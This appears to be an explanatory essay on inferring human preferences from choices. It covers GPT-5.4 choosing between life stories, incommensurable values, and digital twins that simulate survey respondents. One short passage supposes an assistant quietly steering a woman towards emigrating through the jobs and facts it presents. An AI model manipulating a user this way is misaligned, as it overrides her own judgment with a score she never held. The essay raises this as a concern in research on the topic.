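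Response times and eye movements may also help, because they can carry information that choices lack. Xing illustrates this with data from a perceptual task. When people split evenly between two answers, the answers are more likely to be equally good if people took a long time to choose than if they only glanced at them.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. She calls in both cases, but in the first she works out the odds from the cards and in the second from Bob's behaviour. Seeing the calculation would reveal her goal, but the observer would first have to know which activity in her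 brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Another option is to intervene. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who learns by trial and error which of several options works best, while an AI system sees only her choices. If her options succeed 80% and 40% of the time but she fails to notice half of her successes, she will behave exactly like someone who notices every success and whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. The AI system therefore can't distinguish the two, however many choices it sees.

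Confirmation bias is easier to expose. Someone with this bias dismisses failures of an option she already believes in. If the system makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, but she will keep choosing it. The test can't detect someone who overlooks successes, because she sees every failure accurately. Biechy and colleagues prove these results for simple mathematical models of learners. The test also requires the system to sabotage the person's choices, which would seldom be acceptable outside a laboratory.

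### Learning biases where the goal is known

An observer who already knows what people want in one task can learn from their behaviour how they go wrong, and can use this knowledge in tasks where their goals are unknown. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer the players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of the serves.

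*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn a person's planner from data instead of assuming one. This could give better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But the method had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a neural network could learn, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour labelled with the reward functions behind them. The network can infer rewards from behaviour that is far from optimal, without a model of the mistakes.

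The theorem still applies to this approach, because someone has to supply the known goals and can get them wrong. For example, a father playing chess with his six-year-old may be trying to lose. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks. A tennis professional's beliefs about her serve come from years of practice and immediate feedback, so they may be little help in predicting how she would misjudge a pension. Still, this is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and researchers can test part of it by checking whether biases inferred from one task with a known goal predict behaviour in another.

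### Acting on what the data do settle

An observer doesn't need to know which reward function is true if every one that fits the data recommends the same action. Rawat and Rust point to recent work in econometrics showing that some predictions about new policies hold for all the reward functions that fit the data, while others depend on which one the analyst picks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training chatbots on human comparisons can produce useful behaviour, but that the learned reward is not a measure of people's welfare without further assumptions.

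An assistant could follow the same rule with the woman and her sweets. It could safely remind her about a dentist's appointment, because she would probably welcome that whether she is weak-willed or simply likes sweets. It should ask before emptying the drawer, because that would help her if she is weak-willed but annoy her if she simply likes sweets. But the assistant must first set aside the anti-rational account and the other degenerate ones, because no action is good under every possible reward function.

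## Choosing between whole lives

Governments also have to guess what people want. A speed limit or a pollution rule costs money and lengthens some lives, so whoever sets it has to assume how much income people would give up to live longer. Economists usually estimate this from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. But the people who take those jobs may care less about safety than others, and few people can judge a tiny change in their risk of death. *Living Large or Long* (Chandra et al., 2025) proposes the more direct method of showing people two complete lives and asking which they would prefer for themselves.

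Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same choices to Americans and to GPT-5.4 in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. A language model has no life to look back on, so this is a hard test of whether text alone contains enough information to show what people value.

### Two life stories

A research assistant wrote 28 life stories in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The paper illustrates the format with a story not used in the survey. In it, Mia Cassopolis grows up in Tennessee playing folk music with her father and brothers. She forms a band with her brothers, spends much of her tour money on cowboy boots, and never marries or has children. She dies of meningitis four days after the diagnosis.

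Each choice paired two stories about people of the same sex. A computer randomly gave each person an age at death from 60 to 90 and a household income within a third of a typical figure for their occupation. It also varied the year of death. In a quarter of pairs, it added a sentence about hardship at work to one of the two lives, such as the one about Mia's arguments with her siblings on tour. It added sentences about good health in the same way. Because these details were random, the researchers could measure each one's effect separately from the rest of the story.

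People recruited online made six choices in spring 2025, and most made six more about four weeks later. One pair in the second round was an exact repeat. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair. They also checked for people who might be using AI, since chatbot-written answers would have made GPT-5.4 look more human than it is. This left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, which the researchers weighted to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income.

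GPT-5.4 received the same pairs one at a time, with an instruction to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to choose a life immediately, and in the other it could reason first.

The model can't have memorised the human answers, because the researchers collected its choices before they published any results from the survey. Its training data may well have included earlier estimates of what a year of life is worth, along with many obituaries, novels and online discussions of career regrets. Abdel Haq and colleagues think the model learned what people value from writing of this kind, but the timing of the data collection doesn't show which texts it learned from.

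### Separating noise from disagreement

| | A person | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own or their own earlier choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Share of answers that are effectively random | 30% | 9% | 6% |

Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, so it predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. As with smells, this is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's choice is a noisy predictor of another's. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore calculated the highest agreement the model could have reached.

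They start with how often people contradict themselves. Suppose that each person truly prefers one of the two lives, but picks at random with probability r. Two answers from the same person are then related only if both are genuine, which has probability (1 − r)². Setting this equal to the test-retest correlation gives

(1 − r)² = 0.489, so r = 1 − √0.489 ≈ 0.30

If everyone had the same true preferences, two different people's answers would also correlate at 0.489. The actual correlation is 0.217, so people must disagree about some lives. The researchers assume that the size of the majority varies between pairs of lives according to a symmetric beta distribution, which can be bell-shaped or U-shaped. They find that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Because answers are partly random, a survey would show 71% and 29%.

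Now imagine a model that always knows which life the majority prefers, but gives random answers as often as GPT-5.4 does. Its correlation with a person's choice would be the chance that the person's answer is genuine, times the chance that the model's is, times the average gap between majority and minority:

0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.38

The figure is 0.39 with the reasoning version's lower noise. Even a model with no noise would reach only 0.41, because it would still be wrong about everyone in the minority.

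Dividing GPT-5.4's actual correlations by these ideal ones gives the paper's "majority-following rate", which is 0.86 when GPT-5.4 answers at once and 0.92 when it reasons first. The name is slightly misleading because the rate leaves out matches that happen by chance. In the formal model, GPT-5.4 either works out what the majority prefers or picks a life at random, and the rate is how often it works it out. Since a random pick is right half the time, GPT-5.4's underlying preference would match the majority's in about 93% of pairs when it answers at once and 96% when it reasons first.

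The margin of error on the 86% is about 23 percentage points either way, so GPT-5.4 could agree with the majority every time or often disagree with it. The two rates also depend on the assumed curve, and would be 77% and 82% if every pair of lives divided people in the same proportion. The calculation also assumes that GPT-5.4 is as likely to misjudge a lopsided pair as a close one. If it mostly misjudges close pairs, its errors hardly lower the correlation, and it disagrees with the majority more often than the estimate suggests.

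Even so, GPT-5.4's answers clearly reflect a good deal about which lives Americans prefer on average, but they don't reproduce how much Americans differ. If asked about the same pair 100 times and made to answer immediately, it would typically choose the same life about 96 times, whereas people split 71 to 29.

### Pricing a longer life

A model could predict most choices by noticing which story sounds happier, without weighing one good against another. But policymakers need to know the rate at which people trade one good for another. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly each detail affected the choices, then divided that by the effect of income to get a price. Random answers weaken all the effects in the same proportion, so the weakening cancels out in the division.

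The researchers first estimated the value of the fixed parts of each story, such as the person's career, family and hobbies. A value of 0.5 means that these parts make the story as attractive as the average story with about 65% more income. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its values for the 28 stories closely matched people's (R² = 0.84). On average, a story that people valued 10% more was also worth 10% more to the model. When it reasoned first, R² fell to 0.58.

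AI was less accurate at estimating how much people value single details of a life. People's own valuations were precise enough for a comparison only for longevity and hardship at work.

| GPT-5.4's price compared with people's | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

If people would accept a 2% cut in income for a 1% longer life, GPT-5.4 would accept a cut of about 2.9% when answering immediately and 4.5% when reasoning first. The researchers point out that neither difference from people is statistically significant for the version that answers immediately. But both came close to significance, and the test is weak because the estimates are so uncertain. A government that relied on that version's answers would spend nearly 50% more on extending lives than the human answers justify.

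Surprisingly, reasoning improved the model's predictions of choices but made its prices worse. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, which often decide the choice, while weighing income against years relies more on intuition. In the reasoning samples they publish, GPT-5.4 mostly lists each life's good and bad points and then picks a life.

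Results from other OpenAI models are a further reason for caution. Their prices for a longer life ranged from 72% below the human price (GPT-4o mini, a small model) to 42% above it (o3, a reasoning model). The older GPT-4o came within 5%, although it predicted individual choices less accurately than GPT-5.4. Including both versions of GPT-5.4, the highest price was about eight times the lowest. With so much variation, one model was likely to land near the human price, and nobody could have known which without asking people.

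Telling GPT-5.4 about each respondent hardly helped. The researchers first gave it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions, including how important a long life was to them. The model's choices changed, but their correlation with the person's choices stayed between 0.33 and 0.36. A model that applied each person's true preferences without random errors would reach 0.70.

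### What the choices leave out

Abdel Haq and colleagues limit their conclusion to adult Americans, these stories and their estimation method, and say they can't establish whether a model can reveal a particular person's preferences. They are also unsure whether GPT-5.4 has learned what people prefer or the biases that distort their choices. To find out, they suggest testing it on problems where the best answer is known but people often use a faulty rule of thumb. The answers also can't be checked against choices with real stakes, because people can't live the life they pick.

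They also assume that people's preferences don't depend on the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* explains why this can be false with the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would be delighted if somebody else gave her all of it, but she always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Her choices therefore never reveal this preference. Similarly, a mother might think she would have enjoyed a childless life like Mia's more, but choose one with children because rejecting it feels disloyal to her own children.

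The survey also required an answer to every pair, with no option for people who couldn't say which life was better. Some philosophers think "can't say" is often the right answer when two lives are good in very different ways.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that the word covers a jumble of related ideas, all about things that lack a common measure.

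We can test whether the careers are equally good by supposing that the law firm offers slightly more money. The raise makes the legal career better than it was, so if the two careers were equally good before the raise, the legal career must now be better than the musical one. But most people don't think that a small raise settles the choice, so the careers weren't equally good to begin with. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

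The same test applies to life stories. Suppose you can't choose between Mia's life and a schoolteacher's. If giving Mia another $500 a year doesn't make you prefer her life, you weren't indifferent between them.

Some philosophers reject the conclusion. One objection is that one of the lives may be better even though you don't know enough about them, or about yourself, to tell which. John Broome and others think the problem is vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact salary at which law becomes better than music. On this view it can be neither true nor false that law is better, and people mistake this for a fourth possibility.

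Chang accepts that there is a fourth possibility, but thinks the options can still be compared. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone who is comparable with Mozart because he is plainly less creative. Chang thinks that one small drop in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. She calls the two "on a par".

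If people simply lack information, giving them more facts or more time should make their answers more consistent. If the lives are on a par, more facts may not help. Chang thinks that a person can then commit to one option and so create a new reason to prefer it. Someone who commits to the clarinet may prefer it from then on. A system trained on her later choices will learn a real preference, but it would be wrong to infer that she always had it.

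### How many people had no preference?

An even split between two options may mean that people waver, that they disagree with each other, or that nobody has a preference and the survey forced them to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a single round of anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part. Asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, but finding out how many have no preference requires letting them abstain.

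The life-story survey repeated questions but didn't let people abstain, so it can't show how many of the seemingly random answers came from people with no preference. The noise model assumes that everyone prefers one life in every pair and answers at random 30% of the time. But the results could also be explained if, in each pair, 49% of people had a firm preference and always stated it, while the other 51% had none and chose at random each time. People would then repeat 49% + 51%/2, or about 74%, of their choices, as they did in the survey.

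This second account also lowers the estimate of how much people disagree, because at least 95% of those with a preference would have to prefer the same life to produce the observed correlation of 0.217 between two people. The survey results therefore fit a population in which 80% prefer one life and 20% the other, all answering with some noise, as well as they fit one in which half have no preference and almost all the rest agree. The truth could also lie anywhere in between. A system built on the first account would try to learn who belongs to the 20%, while one built on the second would find few people in the minority and should ask more questions instead.

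Even 51% may be too low, because someone who can't choose between two lives may always break the tie in the same way, for example by picking the longer one. Her consistent answers would then look like a strong preference. The theorem excludes this by assuming that forced answers split evenly between the two options, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data that met this assumption.

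Forced choices can also make a reasonable person look confused. If she decides between law and music by tossing a coin, she may pick law on Monday and music on Tuesday. She may even choose the worse-paid legal career over music, then music over the better-paid one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this objection to the data used to train AI systems, in which raters usually have to prefer one of two answers. Some of what engineers treat as human error may therefore result from forcing raters to choose.

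Economists have tried to measure missing preferences in other ways. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal to conclude that someone can't compare two options if she will pay a small sum to postpone the decision. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets people choose several items from a menu. Those who choose the whole menu get a random item from it, while those who choose only some of the items may decide again at the end but have to pay to switch to an item they rejected. This gives people a reason to reject an item only if they are sure they don't want it.

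An AI system could learn from answers like these. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that this would work in practice, because few people know the concept of incommensurability or could reliably distinguish it from being unsure. The small-improvement test avoids part of this problem, since the respondent doesn't need to know the concept. Researchers could show someone the same two lives again, with $500 more for one of them. If she had been indifferent, she should now choose the life with the extra money nearly every time. If the lives were incommensurable for her, or she was unsure which she preferred, she would still waver. The test can't separate incommensurability from uncertainty, but it would show how often a single price misrepresents what people think.

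Language models also often avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred, and each gave one of those answers at least 48% of the time. Companies train chatbots to sound balanced, so this is poor evidence about which choices people find hard. But it suggests that a model forced to answer A or B, as GPT-5.4 was, may seem more decisive than it would if it could answer freely.

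### The case against aiming at preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think gaps in people's preferences are one reason AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may clearly rank the two countries on freedom and on security but have no overall ranking. A reward function gives each country one number, so it has to contain an exchange rate between freedom and security even if she has none.

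This becomes dangerous when a system acts on the function. If an assistant's reward function scores emigration slightly higher, the assistant may steer her towards it through the jobs it finds and the facts it mentions. She might then emigrate because of a score that never reflected anything she thought.

They propose to model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and finally acts on the result, which may leave some options unranked. Several kinds of mathematics can represent this, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities instead of a single one. For example, a person might be sure that an extra year of life is worth more than $5,000 of annual income and less than $20,000, but have no view about the amounts in between. A forced-choice survey would produce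 a single figure within that range.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh price against quality. They want a general assistant to follow standards that fit its role instead. The people affected by the assistant would agree on these standards, much as societies have settled what a good doctor or teacher should do. Such an assistant would help the would-be emigrant think through her decision without pushing her towards either country.

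This is attractive for an adviser, but Wang points out that standards can conflict too. A good careers adviser should be both honest and encouraging, and there is no exact way to weigh one against the other either. Wang also expects preference data to remain important because it is plentiful and because the alternatives tend to depend on experts, which makes them less democratic. Someone also has to find out which standards people accept, which would require more surveys with much the same problems of wording, noise and forced answers.

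Wang suggests that an agent could keep using reward functions and still recognise a hard choice if it had several of them, each with a slightly different but reasonable weighting of the person's values. If all of them score Lisbon above Barcelona for a holiday, the agent books Lisbon. If they don't all give the same ranking, it treats the choice as hard. A slightly cheaper hotel in Lisbon wouldn't make every function rank Lisbon first, so the choice would stay hard, as it does for people in the small-improvement argument. Wang hasn't built such a system, and someone would still have to decide which weightings count as reasonable.

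### Every choice implies a price

Many economists would reply that people trade off supposedly incommensurable things every day. Suppose that a lower speed limit would save 100 years of life annually and cost drivers $20 million in lost time. If the government lowers the limit, it acts as if a year of life is worth at least $200,000, and if it doesn't, it acts as if a year is worth no more than that. It has to do one or the other, so if it declares life and money incommensurable, it still puts a price on life but doesn't examine that price.

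This is true, but it doesn't show that the government had a preference before it decided. If any price between $100,000 and $300,000 for a year of life is reasonable, then either speed limit is defensible, and the government could have picked one without already preferring it. The range still rules out some policies, such as spending $1 million to save one year.

The economists' case is strongest when somebody makes many such decisions. Suppose a government spends $30 million on a road where each year of life saved costs $250,000, and refuses to spend anything on another where it costs $150,000. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they are wasteful, because the $30 million saves 120 years of life on the first road and would have saved 200 on the second. The government should therefore use the same price for a year of life everywhere, even if it could reasonably have chosen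 a different one.

A similar argument applies to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a musician who switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she first turned down, then to a musical career slightly worse than her original one. If she can't rank law against music, each switch seems permissible, but she ends up with a worse career than she started with. She might then pay to get her first career back, and could repeat the cycle.

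Some philosophers conclude that a rational person must be able to rank everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, citing replies by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. The musician can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. She rejected the better legal career, so she should refuse the worse one. She has to remember what she turned down, but she doesn't have to rank law against music. More generally, they say a person's preferences can have gaps as long as there is some consistent way to fill them in.

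The government choosing between two roads has to fill in its gap because it needs a price to apply to thousands of decisions. The average from a forced-choice survey is a sensible starting point, provided officials also know how wide the reasonable range is. Someone choosing between law and music may make the choice only once, so she has much less reason to want a fixed exchange rate. An assistant that learned such a rate from other people's choices could tell her what most of them would do, but it should not present that as her own preference.

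## Simulating particular people

GPT-5.4 chose between life stories much as most Americans do, but telling it about a respondent's age, family and values hardly helped it predict that respondent's choices. Other researchers have built "digital twins", which are language models that are given far more information about one real person and answer as that person. Companies already sell digital twins as substitutes for survey respondents and customers, but published tests of them seem to contradict each other.

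### Two hours of interview

In 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. It asked for their life stories, followed up on their answers, and then asked about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

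*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used these data to simulate each participant. For the November 2026 version, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 various kinds of information about a person and told it to imitate that person. They also trained two other models on other participants' answers. The table shows how often each method matched the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

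| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude, with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, with the person's interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on other people's answers, with the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
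| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics predicted individuals' answers only about 1 percentage point better than assuming everybody would give the most common answer. Interviews and survey answers together did much better, improving on that baseline by 13.5 points, which is two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

An earlier version of the study reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. By the same calculation, the figure is now 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). But giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%, and random guessing would score 44%.

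The long interviews may not have been necessary. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Some of these inferences have little to do with preferences, such as inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

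Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. The researchers collected the data before Simile was founded but have revised the paper since.

### The digital twin mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were much less impressed by digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, and gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 so that it could act as that person's twin. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes such as how likely they were to share a news article or apply for a job.

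The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, how closely the twins' answers correlated with people's.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Average correlation |
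|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Once the model had the 14 demographic facts, the 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did improve the correlation, which measures how well its predictions track differences between people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. A model with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by 1 point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

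Peng and colleagues also identified five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers differed from those of a model with only demographics by 13% of the scale on average, and from the real person's by 25%. |
| Uneven accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. |
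| Ideological bias | Twins were more willing than people to accept the use of algorithms in hiring. |
| Too much rationality | An unattractive extra option did not push twins towards a similar but better one, as it does with people. |

The twins sometimes showed human biases when the experiment was famous. For example, they showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic test but not in a new one. GPT-4.1's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so reproducing a well-known result is weak evidence that a twin behaves like a person.

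### Three parts of an answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains much of the disagreement between these studies by splitting each answer into three parts. The first is the item mean, the average human answer to the question. The second is the person's stable deviation from that mean, which remains when they answer again. The third is noise, which changes each time they answer.

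Suppose three people rate how much they like olives, camping and opera from 0 to 10. Each cell below adds the item mean, the stable deviation and the noise, in that order.

| | Olives | Camping | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 | 7 − 2 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Ben | 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 | 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Chloe | 5 − 1 + 0 = 4 | 7 + 0 + 1 = 8 | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 |

A program that predicts 5, 7 and 3 for everybody is off by about 1.6 points on average, which gives it an accuracy of 0.84 by the mega-study's definition. Although the program contains no information about Ben or Chloe, its predictions across the three questions correlate at 0.94 with Ben's answers and perfectly with Chloe's.

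To test whether a model can predict differences between people, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. Ana's rating for olives becomes +2, and a prediction of 6 becomes +1. They then calculate how much of the variance in people's deviations the predicted deviations explain. The program that gives everybody the item mean explains none of it, because its deviations are all zero.

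It's impossible to tell from a single answer how much of a deviation is noise, which is why the smell rankings left personal taste so uncertain. But about 2,000 of the people the twins were modelled on answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. From these answers, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance in deviations is stable and 39% is noise, so a model that can't predict the noise could explain at most about 61% of the variance.

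Existing models explain far less. The table shows accuracy for four datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. The studies measured accuracy differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The original survey behind its twins | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
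| A 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 170 others | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers calculated the item mean from other participants' answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. A company with a new question has no item mean, and may find it useful that GPT-4.1's average answers in the mega-study correlated at 0.77 with people's. But a company that only wants an average doesn't need twins of particular people.

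The twins do contain some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in the mega-study with somebody else's twin, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

### Why the headlines differ

The team that built the original twins reported that the twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test, the twins scored 89%, while predicting the item mean for everyone scored 93%. Peng and colleagues used data from the same people but calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, and knowing the item mean can't improve that correlation. The same approach to building twins therefore looked successful on the first measure and poor on the second.

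The choice of measure also explains why some of Park and colleagues' correlations look so high. On the personality test, simulations with interviews and survey answers correlated with people at 0.86, and even those with only demographics reached 0.73. Peng and colleagues point out that these correlations were calculated across each person's answers rather than across people. Since most people consider themselves more agreeable than neurotic, a model can score well by giving everybody a typical profile. The simulations with only demographics were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than predicting the average for everybody. Interviews and survey answers did help, reducing the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people's own repeated answers.

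A twin can also contain useful information about someone and still predict that person less accurately than the item mean does. Suppose that a twin gets the averages right and its deviations correlate with people's at r. If its deviations are s times as spread out as people's, then

Twin's squared error / item mean's squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

In the mega-study, the twins' answers to a typical question were 0.63 times as spread out as people's (s = 0.63). With a correlation of 0.2, a twin's squared error is 1 + 0.40 − 0.25, or about 1.15, times the item mean's. If the company moved every prediction closer to the average until s fell to 0.2, the twin's squared error would be 0.96 times the item mean's. At this correlation, the twins' answers vary too much to predict individuals well, even though they vary too little to reproduce a population's spread.

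None of this explains why Claude did much better on the General Social Survey than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. The most likely reason is that Claude had more relevant information.

### Information that bears on the question

Some people give higher ratings than others on almost everything. In the table above, Ana's stable deviations average +1 and Chloe's −1. A twin could learn this habit from almost any questionnaire, but it accounts for only 6 of the 61 percentage points of stable variance that Ahn and colleagues found. The other 55 come from how a person differs from others on particular questions, as when Ana likes olives but not camping. A personality test and a set of logic puzzles are unlikely to reveal these specific differences.

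This may be why GPT-4.1-mini did much better on some questions than others. It explained 13.4% of the variance through these question-specific differences on ten questions about whether people supported various policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's answers to those 29 questions contained nearly as much stable variance. People's earlier answers covered their politics and economic preferences, which are relevant to whether they support a policy.

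Park and colleagues' simulations had even more relevant information. To predict a person's answer to one question in the General Social Survey, Claude could use their answers to most of the other questions. If someone has little confidence in Congress and the press, for instance, a model can guess how they feel about the Supreme Court. The interviews also covered many of the same subjects as the survey. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, warn that this overlap may account for part of the gain. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but differently worded questions can still concern the same subject.

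Deng and colleagues therefore tested twins on material that the interviews had not discussed. They interviewed homeowners for about half an hour about windows and doors, then had the twins predict the homeowners' reactions to a manufacturer's real advertisements, mailers and marketing claims. Twins built from interviews predicted these reactions better than twins given only demographics. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions got longer and deeper answers than a fixed list of questions did, but the resulting twins were no more accurate. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved the predictions of ratings. A company that wants to predict someone's reaction to a new advertisement may therefore learn more from their reaction to an old one than from a longer interview.

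Relevant information can also reduce the distortions that Peng and colleagues found. With only demographics, Claude's simulation of a person matched a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the first figure fell to 64% and the second rose to 73%. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and differences in accuracy between education groups became no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answered. The simulations still exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments, but the median factor fell from 8.2 to 4.9.

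### Learning from other people's answers

Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of a person's earlier answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. They calculated the weights for each question from other participants' answers to it. The formula explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in the original survey, two to three times as much as the language models explained from the same records.

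The regression had the important advantage of learning from other people how their earlier answers related to the new question, which a language model has to guess. The records therefore contained more information about each person than the language models used. But even the regression's 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance. The rest probably depends mostly on tastes that the records don't cover, although a more flexible formula might explain more of it. People's own earlier answers to the same question recovered 58% of the stable question-specific differences, while GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10%.

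A language model can learn from other people's answers too, through fine-tuning. Park and colleagues' Qwen model matched 69.0% of people's answers before fine-tuning and 75.2% afterwards. This required detailed information about each person, and fine-tuning with only demographics gave 62.2%. The decision trees reached 72.6% without a language model, so once researchers have many human answers to a question, adding a language model gains only a few percentage points.

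Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in two of Ahn and colleagues' datasets. In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 brought the variation in the twins' answers close to that in people's, but made the twins worse at telling people apart. The variance explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. On the original survey, it fell from 5.7% to 0.5% when GPT-4.1-mini was fine-tuned.

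One difference is that Park and colleagues trained their model on the questions they wanted to predict, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had to answer new ones. In the social science experiments, which tested both, one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies. Fine-tuning therefore looks promising for filling in answers to questions that some people have already answered, but much less promising for replacing those people, because somebody has to collect their answers first.

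### Newer models

Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025), including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments. Turning off GPT-4.1's randomness raised its average correlation to 0.23, and none of the alternatives did better. Gemini 3 Pro was the newest of these, and a model from late 2026 might do better on the same outcomes.

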